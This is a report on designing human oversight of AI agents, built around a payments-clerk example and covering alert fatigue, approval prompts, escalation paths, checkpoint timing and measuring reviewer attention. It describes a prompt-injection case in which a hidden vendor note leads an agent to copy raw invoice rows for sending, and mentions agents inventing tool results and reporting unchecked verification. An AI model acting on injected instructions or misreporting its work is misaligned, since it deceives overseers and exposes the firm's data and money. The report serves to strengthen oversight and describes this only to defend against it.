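Suppose the firm's software flags 16 of the 20 wrong payments each week, but also 5% of the 980 correct ones. The clerk gets 65 alerts, and only about a quarter of them are for wrong payments.

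| Situation | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 errors, 5% of correct payments flagged | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 20 errors, 1% of correct payments flagged | 16 | 9.8 | 62% |
| 5 errors, 5% of correct payments flagged | 4 | 49.8 | 7% |

If the agent improves and the flag stays the same (last row), the flag still finds four errors in five, but the clerk now opens 13 alerts for each real error.

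A vendor's test can understate the share of false alerts if errors are more common in the test than in the firm's own work. In one test of the monitor built by Hossain and colleagues, 107 of 112 alerts were real (95.5%), but half of the 240 cases were violations. If the monitor performed equally well on the firm's payments, where 2% are wrong, it would raise about 18 real alerts and 41 false ones per 1,000 payments, so only about 30% of its alerts would be real.

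Checking 65 payments costs 130 dollars and, at a 60% catch rate, saves 3,840 dollars, so the time spent on false alerts is justified. The larger risk is that false alerts make the clerk less careful with the real ones.

The firm could use a stricter flag, which would raise fewer false alerts but probably miss more errors. Suppose the stricter flag marks only 1% of correct payments but finds 12 of the 20 errors instead of 16. With the original flag and a 60% catch rate, the clerk stops 9.6 errors a week. To stop as many with the stricter flag, the clerk would need a catch rate of 80%. The firm would have to test whether fewer false alerts improve the clerk's attention that much.

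### The cry-wolf effect and alert fatigue

To miss as few dangers as possible, designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people who experience many false alarms may trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*.

A single false alarm may make people slower to respond to later alarms. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false warning moved over more slowly after a later warning than drivers who had received only true ones. Two false warnings had no greater effect than one.

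The effect doesn't always appear. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts at five facilities that warned controllers of aircraft getting too close together. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond more slowly or less often to true ones. Controllers had often acted before the alert, which suggests that they were watching the traffic themselves. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally despite different rates of false alarms. The payments clerk is in a weaker position than the controllers because the clerk may know nothing about a payment until the alert arrives.

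Hospitals have more experience with frequent alerts. At one children's hospital, fewer than 1% of bedside monitor alarms required action, and nurses took over 10 minutes on average to respond, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that they responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm and in 10.4 minutes to the rest. They also became 15% slower with each hour of the shift. A clear mark of severity seems to help people choose which alert to answer first, provided that the firm doesn't put it on every alert.

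Alert fatigue could mean that people have too many alerts to sort through, or that they stop noticing an alert as it becomes familiar. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not fall over time, but only six reminders were suitable for that test.

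These comparisons are between clinicians, so the extra reminders may not have caused the difference. Still, they suggest removing repeated alerts before redesigning the alert itself. Once the clerk has confirmed a supplier's new account and an authorised person has updated the file, next month's invoice should not trigger the same question.

A clerk who dismisses most alerts may be right to do so. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns that overriding an alert isn't proof of fatigue, since the alert may be a duplicate or the case may be a known exception. The firm should check what happened to the payments behind the dismissed alerts before blaming the clerk.

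### Who receives the request

An escalated request should go first to someone who can find out the answer. For the packaging supplier, that is the clerk, who can phone the number in the supplier file rather than the one on the invoice, which could belong to the fraudster. The firm should name one person, because colleagues who share an inbox can each assume another has dealt with the request.

The recipient also needs the power to stop the payment. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied an escalation path at a Shanghai hospital, where software checks each prescription before the pharmacy dispenses it. In 2024 it flagged 123,914 prescriptions at three levels:

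| Level | What the physician had to do | Share of flagged prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason for keeping it | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

The table shows that a notice requiring no response stops almost nothing. The firm should expect much the same if it emails the clerk about the new account but releases the payment without waiting for a reply. The table doesn't show that the mandatory alerts were more accurate, because the levels covered different problems and nobody established which prescriptions were harmful.

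When a physician gave a reason for ignoring a warning, the software passed the case to a pharmacist if one was online. Pharmacists disapproved of 220 prescriptions. Physicians rejected the pharmacist's decision in 60 of these cases by giving a further reason, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead. Letting the physician overrule the pharmacist may be right in medicine, where the physician knows the patient. But in the payments firm, the person who ordered the packaging shouldn't be able to overrule the clerk's decision about the account just by typing "known supplier".

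### What the request contains

An approval prompt that describes only the next action can leave out the reason to refuse it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A malicious instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see the problem.

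They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
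| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence probably helped too, but the improvement over the log after statistical adjustment was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, and people miss more unsafe requests when they are rare.

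Their design repeats the user's instruction word for word, shows the exact action that the software will carry out, states the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and links each claim to evidence. If the details change after the person has approved them, the software checks again. For the packaging supplier, the request might look like this:

| Part | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
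| What the firm authorised | "Pay undisputed invoices that match an order from this department" |
| Action | Send 4,000 dollars to the account ending 7731 at 4 p.m. today |
| Consequence | The money goes to an account this supplier has never used, and the firm may be unable to recover it |
| Evidence | Supplier file: account ending 2048, used for 14 payments. Invoice and email of 3 May: account ending 7731 |
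| Not known | Whether the supplier sent the email |
| Alternatives | Phone the supplier and confirm an account; keep the payment on hold; reject the invoice |

The alternatives matter because a choice between only "approve" and "deny" can push a busy clerk towards paying a supplier who is waiting. The consequence line also carries a risk, because the clerk may believe it when it's wrong. Hossain and colleagues didn't test how people respond to wrong summaries.

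### When to ask during a long task

An agent making a 20-step payment could ask for confirmation after every step, only at the end, or somewhere in between. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of these checks as a problem of minimising how long the task takes. In its study of eight people supervising agents, participants usually checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went back through the steps to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the rest.

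Their model estimates the time from the last confirmed step to the end of the task, for each possible place to ask next:

expected time = time to confirm + *P*(no error) × time for the remaining steps + Σ *P*(first error at step *m*) × (time to find, correct and redo + time for the remaining steps from *m*)

The sum covers every step since the last confirmation. If each step has the same chance *p* of being right, the chance that the first error comes at the *m*th step after that confirmation is *p*^(*m*−1) × (1 − *p*). The software works backwards from the end of the task to find the confirmation points that give the lowest expected time.

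Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of 12, and each step takes 10 seconds. If the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo ten steps, which takes 100 seconds. If the person checks after step 4, the agent redoes two steps in 20 seconds.

In an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents, confirmation points chosen by the model cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Tasks with an early error took about 29% less time, but those with a late error took 4.5% more. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred being asked partway through.

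The saving would be smaller with a reliable agent, since six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error. The model also assumes that people who confirm a step have judged it correctly, but often they haven't. Because it measures time but not harm, it could allow an agent to send 4,000 dollars without confirmation if asking for it took longer on average. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory confirmation before high-stakes actions to future work, but the payments firm needs it now, regardless of the model's results for the other steps.

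Zhou and colleagues also suggest updating each step's estimated reliability as the agent succeeds or fails. As with the firm's risk score, unchecked work should not count as success. If the software starts with a record of nine successes in ten and then counts 90 unchecked payments as successes, its estimate rises from 90% to 99% and it asks for confirmation less often.

### Time to understand the situation

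A person who receives a request late may have time to respond but not to judge the situation. The clearest evidence comes from cars that drive themselves in some conditions and prompt the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to make their first deliberate input. The averages for individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers took much longer than average, so a deadline based on the average would give them too little time.

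A driver's first input also comes well before full control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) analysed simulator experiments in which drivers needed eight to ten seconds after taking over to steady their steering and speed. It also cites earlier experiments in which drivers took between 11.5 and 28.7 seconds on average to report that they felt stable. Drivers of real cars don't always get that long. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before leaving their lane.

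An early warning can help people check the situation before they take control. In *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, between 17.9% and 25.6% of drivers who had no warning took control before looking back at the road, compared with fewer than 2.6% of those who were first asked to watch the road.

Those timings, measured in seconds, don't apply to payments, but the same problem arises. A clerk who gets the request at 3:55 p.m. has time to click a button by 4 p.m. but not to reach the supplier. Liang and colleagues recommend predicting how long the person will need and adding a buffer. If most calls to suppliers take 20 minutes but one in ten takes three hours because nobody picks up, a one-hour deadline is too short. A notice at 9 a.m. that two account changes need calls that day would let the clerk plan the calls.

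Giving people more time to respond doesn't always help. Liang and colleagues report that very early requests to take over can seem like false alarms, and that very long time limits can make drivers less alert. Similarly, a clerk with two weeks to make a decision may forget about it.

### If nobody answers

Every deadline needs a default action for when nobody responds. In the Shanghai hospital, the software issued the prescription if the pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds. This happened in 295 of 1,384 pharmacist reviews, or about one in five, although physicians or the system still stopped 74 of those prescriptions. A short time limit reduces patients' waiting time, but with this default, a pharmacist's failure to respond in time counts as approval.

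Stopping can also do harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes an alert that was almost impossible to override and caused clinically important delays to treatment. Whether an agent stops or proceeds by default should depend on how much harm waiting would do compared with a mistake.

If there is a 10% chance that the packaging supplier's new account is fraudulent, releasing the payment carries an expected loss of 400 dollars, since a fraudster is unlikely to return the money. If paying a day late costs 20 dollars, the firm should hold the payment. For an 800-dollar customs fee with a 10% chance of being a duplicate, the expected loss is at most 80 dollars. If waiting would leave goods at the port at a cost of 300 dollars a day, the firm should pay the fee and reclaim any duplicate later. Planning to reclaim a mistaken payment is reasonable only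 when the recipient is likely to return it, as a customs office is.

While an escalation is pending, the agent can usually continue with other work. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. Anthropic chose this partly because a false alarm then leads to one retry instead of ending the session. The payments agent can likewise process the other 999 payments while one awaits review, but this is safe only if the doubt is limited to that payment. If the supplier file may be corrupt, the agent should stop the whole batch.

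Repeated blocks need their own rule. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If it is running without a user to ask, it shuts the process down. The payments firm shouldn't copy those numbers. Auto mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's March test, so twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 actions. The payments flag marks 65 payments in 1,000, so it would reach twenty after about 300 payments, in a normal week. Reaching 100 flags in a week, or three changed accounts in a day, would be a better sign of something unusual.

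Going back to manual approval also only helps if the person looks carefully, and Anthropic's own testers let most of the dangerous commands through. The person taking over should therefore see which actions the check blocked, and why, before getting any new approval prompt.

### Returning the decision

The clerk's answer has to reach the agent in a form that covers only this case. Anthropic found that auto mode's checker sometimes allowed an action because the user had approved a similar one earlier. An agent told "The new account is fine" could likewise treat another supplier's new account as approved. "Pay invoice 612 to the account ending 7731" is harder to misapply because it specifies a single payment.

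The log should record who decided, when, on what evidence, and whether the decision came from a person or from a deadline passing. If the log records a timeout as an approval, the firm will count a payment that nobody examined as verified.

The outcome should also reach whoever maintains the flag. In the Shanghai hospital, the review software was missing overdoses of a nasal spray for children. The prescribing system entered the number of sprays for each nostril, but the review software read it as the total for both, so a double dose looked correct. Pharmacists found the mismatch and changed the rule in April 2024. The software had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. A clerk who keeps finding errors that the flag missed may have found a similar fault and needs someone to report it to.

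### The complete path

For the packaging supplier's payment, the firm could set the following path in advance:

| Time | Step | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 4 p.m. | Software finds that the account differs from the supplier file and blocks release until a person decides | The agent or the clerk can still raise the question before release |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The clerk receives the request at the top of the list, because it has the largest possible loss | If the clerk hasn't opened it by 11 a.m., it goes to a named deputy |
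| By 2 p.m. | The clerk or deputy phones the supplier, using the number in the file | If the supplier can't be reached, the finance manager receives the request and a note of the calls |
| By 4 p.m. | The manager rejects the invoice or extends the hold, and can approve the new account only after someone has confirmed it with the supplier | With no decision, the payment stays on hold, the agent sends the supplier an approved notice of delay, and the request heads Wednesday's list |
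| After the decision | Software applies it to this invoice only and records it in the log | If the payment details change, the request starts again |

Suppose the clerk reaches the supplier at 11:40 a.m. and learns that it hasn't changed its bank. The clerk rejects the new account, and the software releases the $4,000 to the old one, which the supplier has just confirmed. The clerk also tells the finance manager, who has the software search the queue for other invoices that rely on emails from the same sender. The software finds two and puts both on hold.

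## Keeping supervisors attentive and skilled

Escalating cases to a clerk works only if the clerk is alert and knows what to look for. Attention fades within hours but returns with rest, so a clerk who checks invoices badly late on Friday may check them well on Monday. Skill fades over months and returns only with practice, so rest will not help a clerk who has forgotten what a genuine foreign invoice looks like.

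### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which concerns factories and aircraft, is the classic account of both problems. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which mostly means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but people lose skill when the machine does the work. The process is also likely to be behaving strangely when the machine fails, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

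Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in. She also reports a concern that the former manual operators who first supervise an automated plant have skills the next generation won't have. The payments firm's clerk, for example, scheduled payments by hand for years before the agent arrived, but the clerk's successor may never have done so.

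Bainbridge supports her argument with little data, and some of the argument applies only loosely to payments. A clerk with a one-day hold on payments doesn't have to react as quickly as a pilot, or memorize account numbers that are stored in the supplier file. But the clerk still has to recognize invoices that look wrong, and that skill probably comes from handling many invoices.

### Recording a judgement first

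Attention is hard to observe. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that people can feel attentive and look busy without examining the part of the work that needs judgement. A remedy should therefore help people catch more errors, not just look more careful.

One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the agent's, so that its answer can't influence theirs. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that makes people think before they can continue. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose.

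Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs before generative AI was widespread. They analysed answers from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some rounds, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

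| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced the harm from wrong suggestions by a little under half. They didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

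People's opinions of the system were a poor guide to how well it served them. Those who liked and trusted it more tended to do worse when it was wrong. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but they were almost as willing to use them often (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and that difference could be due to chance.

Recording a judgement first adds little work for the payments clerk, because comparing the invoice with the supplier file is already part of a three-minute check. The firm has to decide when to reveal the agent's summary. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) notes that forcing designs generally use a fixed criterion, such as a set time or a required action. People can complete a required action without paying attention, as Bainbridge's log-keepers showed. Asking the clerk whether the two account numbers match would therefore be a better check than asking the clerk to copy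 one.

### Questions about a plan

A question can also interrupt a hasty approval. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that an AI model had produced in advance. Three of the five contained a plausible error. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, and another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both, and a control group got no questions.

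People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who answered what-if questions. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of question is better than none. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful, so clerks given the choice would probably pick the worse kind.

A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the result less certain. It ranks the assumptions group last for accuracy instead of first, and reverses both the order of the other groups and the difference between flawed and correct tasks. The paper describes the two rankings as consistent, so the second analysis may have swapped the labels for right and wrong answers.

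Mitchell and colleagues suggest keeping such questions for high-stakes moments. Before approving a supplier's new account, the payments clerk might have to write down what the approval assumes and what evidence supports it, which could take two minutes. Answering the same question on all 250 weekly checks would take more than eight hours, and the clerk would soon start repeating a stock answer.

### Batches, breaks and rotation

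People may stop paying attention partly because of how the agent presents its work. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), software engineers using a coding agent concentrated hardest while planning the task. They became less engaged as the agent produced more information than they wanted to read. When they evaluated the result, they put little effort into checking it and mostly ignored how the agent had produced it.

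Mitchell and colleagues propose that the agent finish a meaningful unit of work and then show all the changes together. For payments, software could group the day's queue by the type of error to check for, showing ten possible duplicates and then ten changed accounts, for example. The clerk would make one kind of comparison at a time and might notice that three suppliers had changed to the same bank. This is plausible but seems untested with agents. The main drawback is delay, since an early mistake can affect a whole batch before anyone sees it. That is acceptable for payments because of the one-day hold, but it wouldn't be for an agent deleting files.

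There is also little direct evidence that breaks help. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but nobody tested whether a rest would have helped. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from research on people watching for rare events. A clerk opening invoices has more to do than someone watching for rare events, so half an hour is a cautious starting point for the length of a session.

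The firm can still work out how much breaks would have to raise the catch rate to cover their cost. The 250 weekly checks take 12.5 hours, or five half-hour sessions a day. If switching to and from other work wastes five minutes per session, splitting the checks this way costs about 83 dollars a week. The 250 payments contain about 15.3 errors, so raising the catch rate by one percentage point saves about 61 dollars a week. The breaks would therefore cover their cost if they raised the catch rate by about 1.4 percentage points.

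Rotation means moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with the agent and without it. It gives the clerk a change and keeps a deputy in practice. But someone who has just rotated in won't know that a supplier phoned yesterday about a new account. Bainbridge describes manual operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A deputy taking over the payments queue needs a handover for the same reason.

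### Training on failures

People seem to learn more from seeing a system fail than from being told that it might. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, which used a simulated space capsule. During training, an automated aid gave some people false diagnoses, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had received false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly.

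Bahner and colleagues then tested whether people also learn from problems that the aid fails to report. They analysed results from 23 engineering students, who had all been told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. About half also encountered two unreported faults during training, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected.

| Later event | Warning only | Warning and experience of missed faults |
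|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

The students who had only heard a warning seem to have learned from their first missed fault in the test what the others had learned in training. It is much better to learn this by missing a fault in a simulation than by missing one in a real payment.

The lesson didn't carry over to other kinds of failure, though. At the end of the session, 74% of the students accepted a false diagnosis, with little difference between the two groups. A fifth of those who accepted it had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. In the earlier experiment, too, people who had experienced false diagnoses didn't watch more closely for unreported faults. Training therefore has to include each kind of failure that matters.

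Training with exposure to failures also has limits. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. The two experiments are consistent with this, because exposure to failures reduced particular lapses but didn't eliminate them. The students also took the test on the same day as the training, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts.

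The payments firm could build a practice set from old payments, including a duplicate, an outdated account, a misread foreign invoice and an "account verified" report made without any comparison. The clerk would work through these cases outside the live queue and then see the answers. Bainbridge advises against artificially raising a live system's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the system. Practice cases avoid that problem, although planted errors in the live queue are still useful for testing.

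### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. Some took place in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and the rest in the three months after, when doctors used it for some procedures but not others.

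The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, but these were rare.

This was an observational comparison, so other changes could explain the fall, though it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' age and sex. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits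 instead.

The results with AI switched on give another reason for doubt. According to a press release on the science news site Scimex, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those procedures, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Yet randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points on average. Something besides lost skill, such as workload or a different mix of patients, may therefore have lowered detection in the second period.

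A Norwegian follow-up found no lasting drop in how often doctors found a polyp (a growth) at least 5 millimetres across. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
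|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the less experienced doctors, the apparent gain after AI was removed almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom performed few colonoscopies in the last period. Six doctors did worse than at the start, five did better and two did about the same.

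Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If people search less actively while they expect help, their performance could recover once the help is gone. But the Norwegian study doesn't rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

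A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years, and the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves. A payments clerk may stop scheduling payments altogether, so the colonoscopy results could understate how much skill the clerk will lose. The results also do not reliably predict how fast the clerk will lose it.

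### Practising without the agent

Bainbridge suggests giving operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that isn't feasible. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that organisations should require such practice instead of relying on individuals to arrange it. It gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may lose their intuitive sense of what a contract has left out.

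The payments firm can combine practice with checking. Each week, software could pick 20 of the 250 payments due for a check and hide the agent's version. The clerk would schedule these from the invoice and the supplier file, then compare the result with the agent's version before releasing the payment. If this takes six minutes per payment instead of three, the practice costs an extra 40 dollars a week. Recording a judgement before seeing the agent's version will probably help the clerk catch more errors than an ordinary check would, so the firm should calculate a separate catch rate for these payments.

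### Whether people will adapt

One objection to redesigning work to protect supervisors' attention and skill is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. On this view, the harm to both is modest and temporary.

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. First, an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise during a long plan, whereas a search engine returns results for the person to judge. Second, people already report losing concentration and skill, and a brain-recording study found weaker connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Third, agents are changing faster than people can adapt, and better reasoning can make some failures worse, such as inventing the results of tools.

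The first reply is the strongest, because supervising a running plan is more demanding than judging a list of links. The second is weaker because the reports include blog and Reddit posts, and writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent. The third shows that old habits can become outdated, but new agents may also come with better automated checks.

People adapt when they can see their mistakes. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after learning how their first solutions had done, and Bahner's students noticed the second missed fault much more often than the first. But a clerk can't learn from a duplicate payment that nobody reports, so adaptation depends on the feedback the firm provides, not on time alone.

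### Which remedies have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues sort their proposed remedies into six groups. Theirs is a position paper that tests none of them, and the evidence from elsewhere is uneven:

| Group | Examples | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction before a decision | Recording a judgement first, choosing when to see the AI's answer, questions, required verification | Simulated AI and AI-written plans; with agents, mainly approval prompts |
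| Design of decisions | Limits on the agent, batches, automated checks, better interfaces | Experiments with agents on all but batches |
| Monitoring the supervisor | Review times, rates of disagreement, requests for evidence, planted errors | Records of code reviews and a planted command, used to measure attention and not to improve it |
| Training | Unaided practice, critical evaluation, noticing one's own fatigue | Exposure to failures in a simulated plant; no known test with agents |
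| Workload | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts | Research on vigilance; no known test with agents |
| Roles | Relevant expertise, independence from the result, suitable incentives | No known test with agents |

Experiments with agents have mostly tested software features, which researchers can compare in an hour. Testing rotation or unaided practice would take months and require an employer's cooperation. Readers can therefore infer little from the gaps in the table about which remedies work best. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several, partly because breaks and rotation still work when a supervisor is too tired to notice the need for them.

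### A week for the payments clerk

The firm could build these remedies into the clerk's existing 250 checks:

| When | What happens | Extra weekly cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | The clerk checks 50 payments in five sessions, grouped by the error to look for, with other work in between | 83 |
| Every check | The clerk compares the invoice with the supplier file and records a decision before the agent's summary opens | Almost none |
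| Each change of supplier account, about ten a week | The clerk writes down what the approval assumes and what evidence supports it | 13 |
| Four payments a day | The clerk schedules the payment by hand, then compares it with the agent's version | 40 |
| Wednesday | The deputy does the day's checks, with a 15-minute handover before and after | 40 |
| Friday | The clerk and the deputy spend half an hour on old payments, some with errors, and then see the answers | 40 |

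The extra 216 dollars a week is worth spending if the routine keeps the catch rate at least three and a half percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. That seems achievable, but the firm would have to measure it. The firm would also have to drop any target for payments checked per hour, because such a target would encourage the clerk to rush.

If the week gets too full, the firm should drop the written questions first, since it isn't clear that they work better than no questions. It should keep the Friday exercise, which has better experimental support. If the agent improves, the firm should add more difficult cases, because the clerk will see fewer errors in the live queue.

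## Testing supervision and changing it over time

The clerk's new routine is worthwhile only if it keeps the catch rate higher than it would otherwise be, so the payments firm has to measure that rate. The easiest number to collect is the approval rate, the share of the agent's work that a reviewer approves. But a high approval rate can mean either that the agent is reliable or that the reviewer isn't paying attention.

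### Approval rates

Suppose two reviewers each look at 1,000 payments, made by different agents, and each stops 20:

| | Wrong payments | Wrong payments stopped | Correct payments stopped | Approval rate | Wrong payments that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent, attentive reviewer | 10 | 9 | 11 | 98% | 1 |
| Unreliable agent, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 9 | 11 | 98% | 91 |

To find the difference, somebody has to check a sample of the approved payments, or plant errors and count how many each reviewer stops. Investigating the stopped payments wouldn't reveal it, because each reviewer stopped nine wrong payments and 11 correct ones.

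In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. It later reported a figure of 97% for single actions. The approval rates alone don't show whether the agent had improved, users had become less careful, or Anthropic had counted differently.

### Sensitivity and willingness to stop

The two measures from signal detection theory, sensitivity and the criterion, show more than the approval rate does, because they separate a reviewer's skill from their willingness to stop a payment. Suppose the firm tries out three reviewers on the same 1,000 payments, 20 of them wrong:

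| Reviewer | Wrong payments stopped | Correct payments stopped | Sensitivity | Criterion | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 | 93.9% |
| Ben | 30% | 1% | 1.80 | 1.43 | 98.4% |
| Cara | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 | 94.5% |

Ben tells wrong payments from correct ones almost as well as Ana, but he is more reluctant to stop a payment, so teaching him to recognise bad invoices wouldn't help much. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the perceived negative consequences of errors and of interventions among the influences on how supervisors interpret what they see. Ben may think that holding up a payment will get him into trouble, so the firm could make queries easier and show him the errors he missed. Cara catches no more errors than Ben but queries five times as many correct payments, so she needs practice or better evidence. Her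 approval rate is close to Ana's, so a manager who looked only at approval rates would miss the problem.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula for how much evidence a reviewer should want. In a simplified form, it is:

threshold = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of stopping a correct payment ÷ loss from missing a wrong one)

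If stopping a correct payment costs 20 dollars because it goes out a day late, the threshold is (0.98 ÷ 0.02) × (20 ÷ 400), or 2.45. A reviewer should stop a payment when the evidence is at least 2.45 times as likely on a wrong payment as on a correct one. If the evidence follows the usual bell curves, Ana waits until it is about 3.7 times as likely and Ben until it is about 13 times as likely. Not counting the cost of their time, Ana's decisions save the firm 3,820 dollars and Ben's save 2,204.

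A test that counted only the errors caught would give a perfect score to someone who stopped every payment. To avoid this kind of problem, Peh and colleagues included true but surprising statements along with the false ones. The payments firm could likewise include correct payments that look odd, such as one for an unusually large invoice that matches its order.

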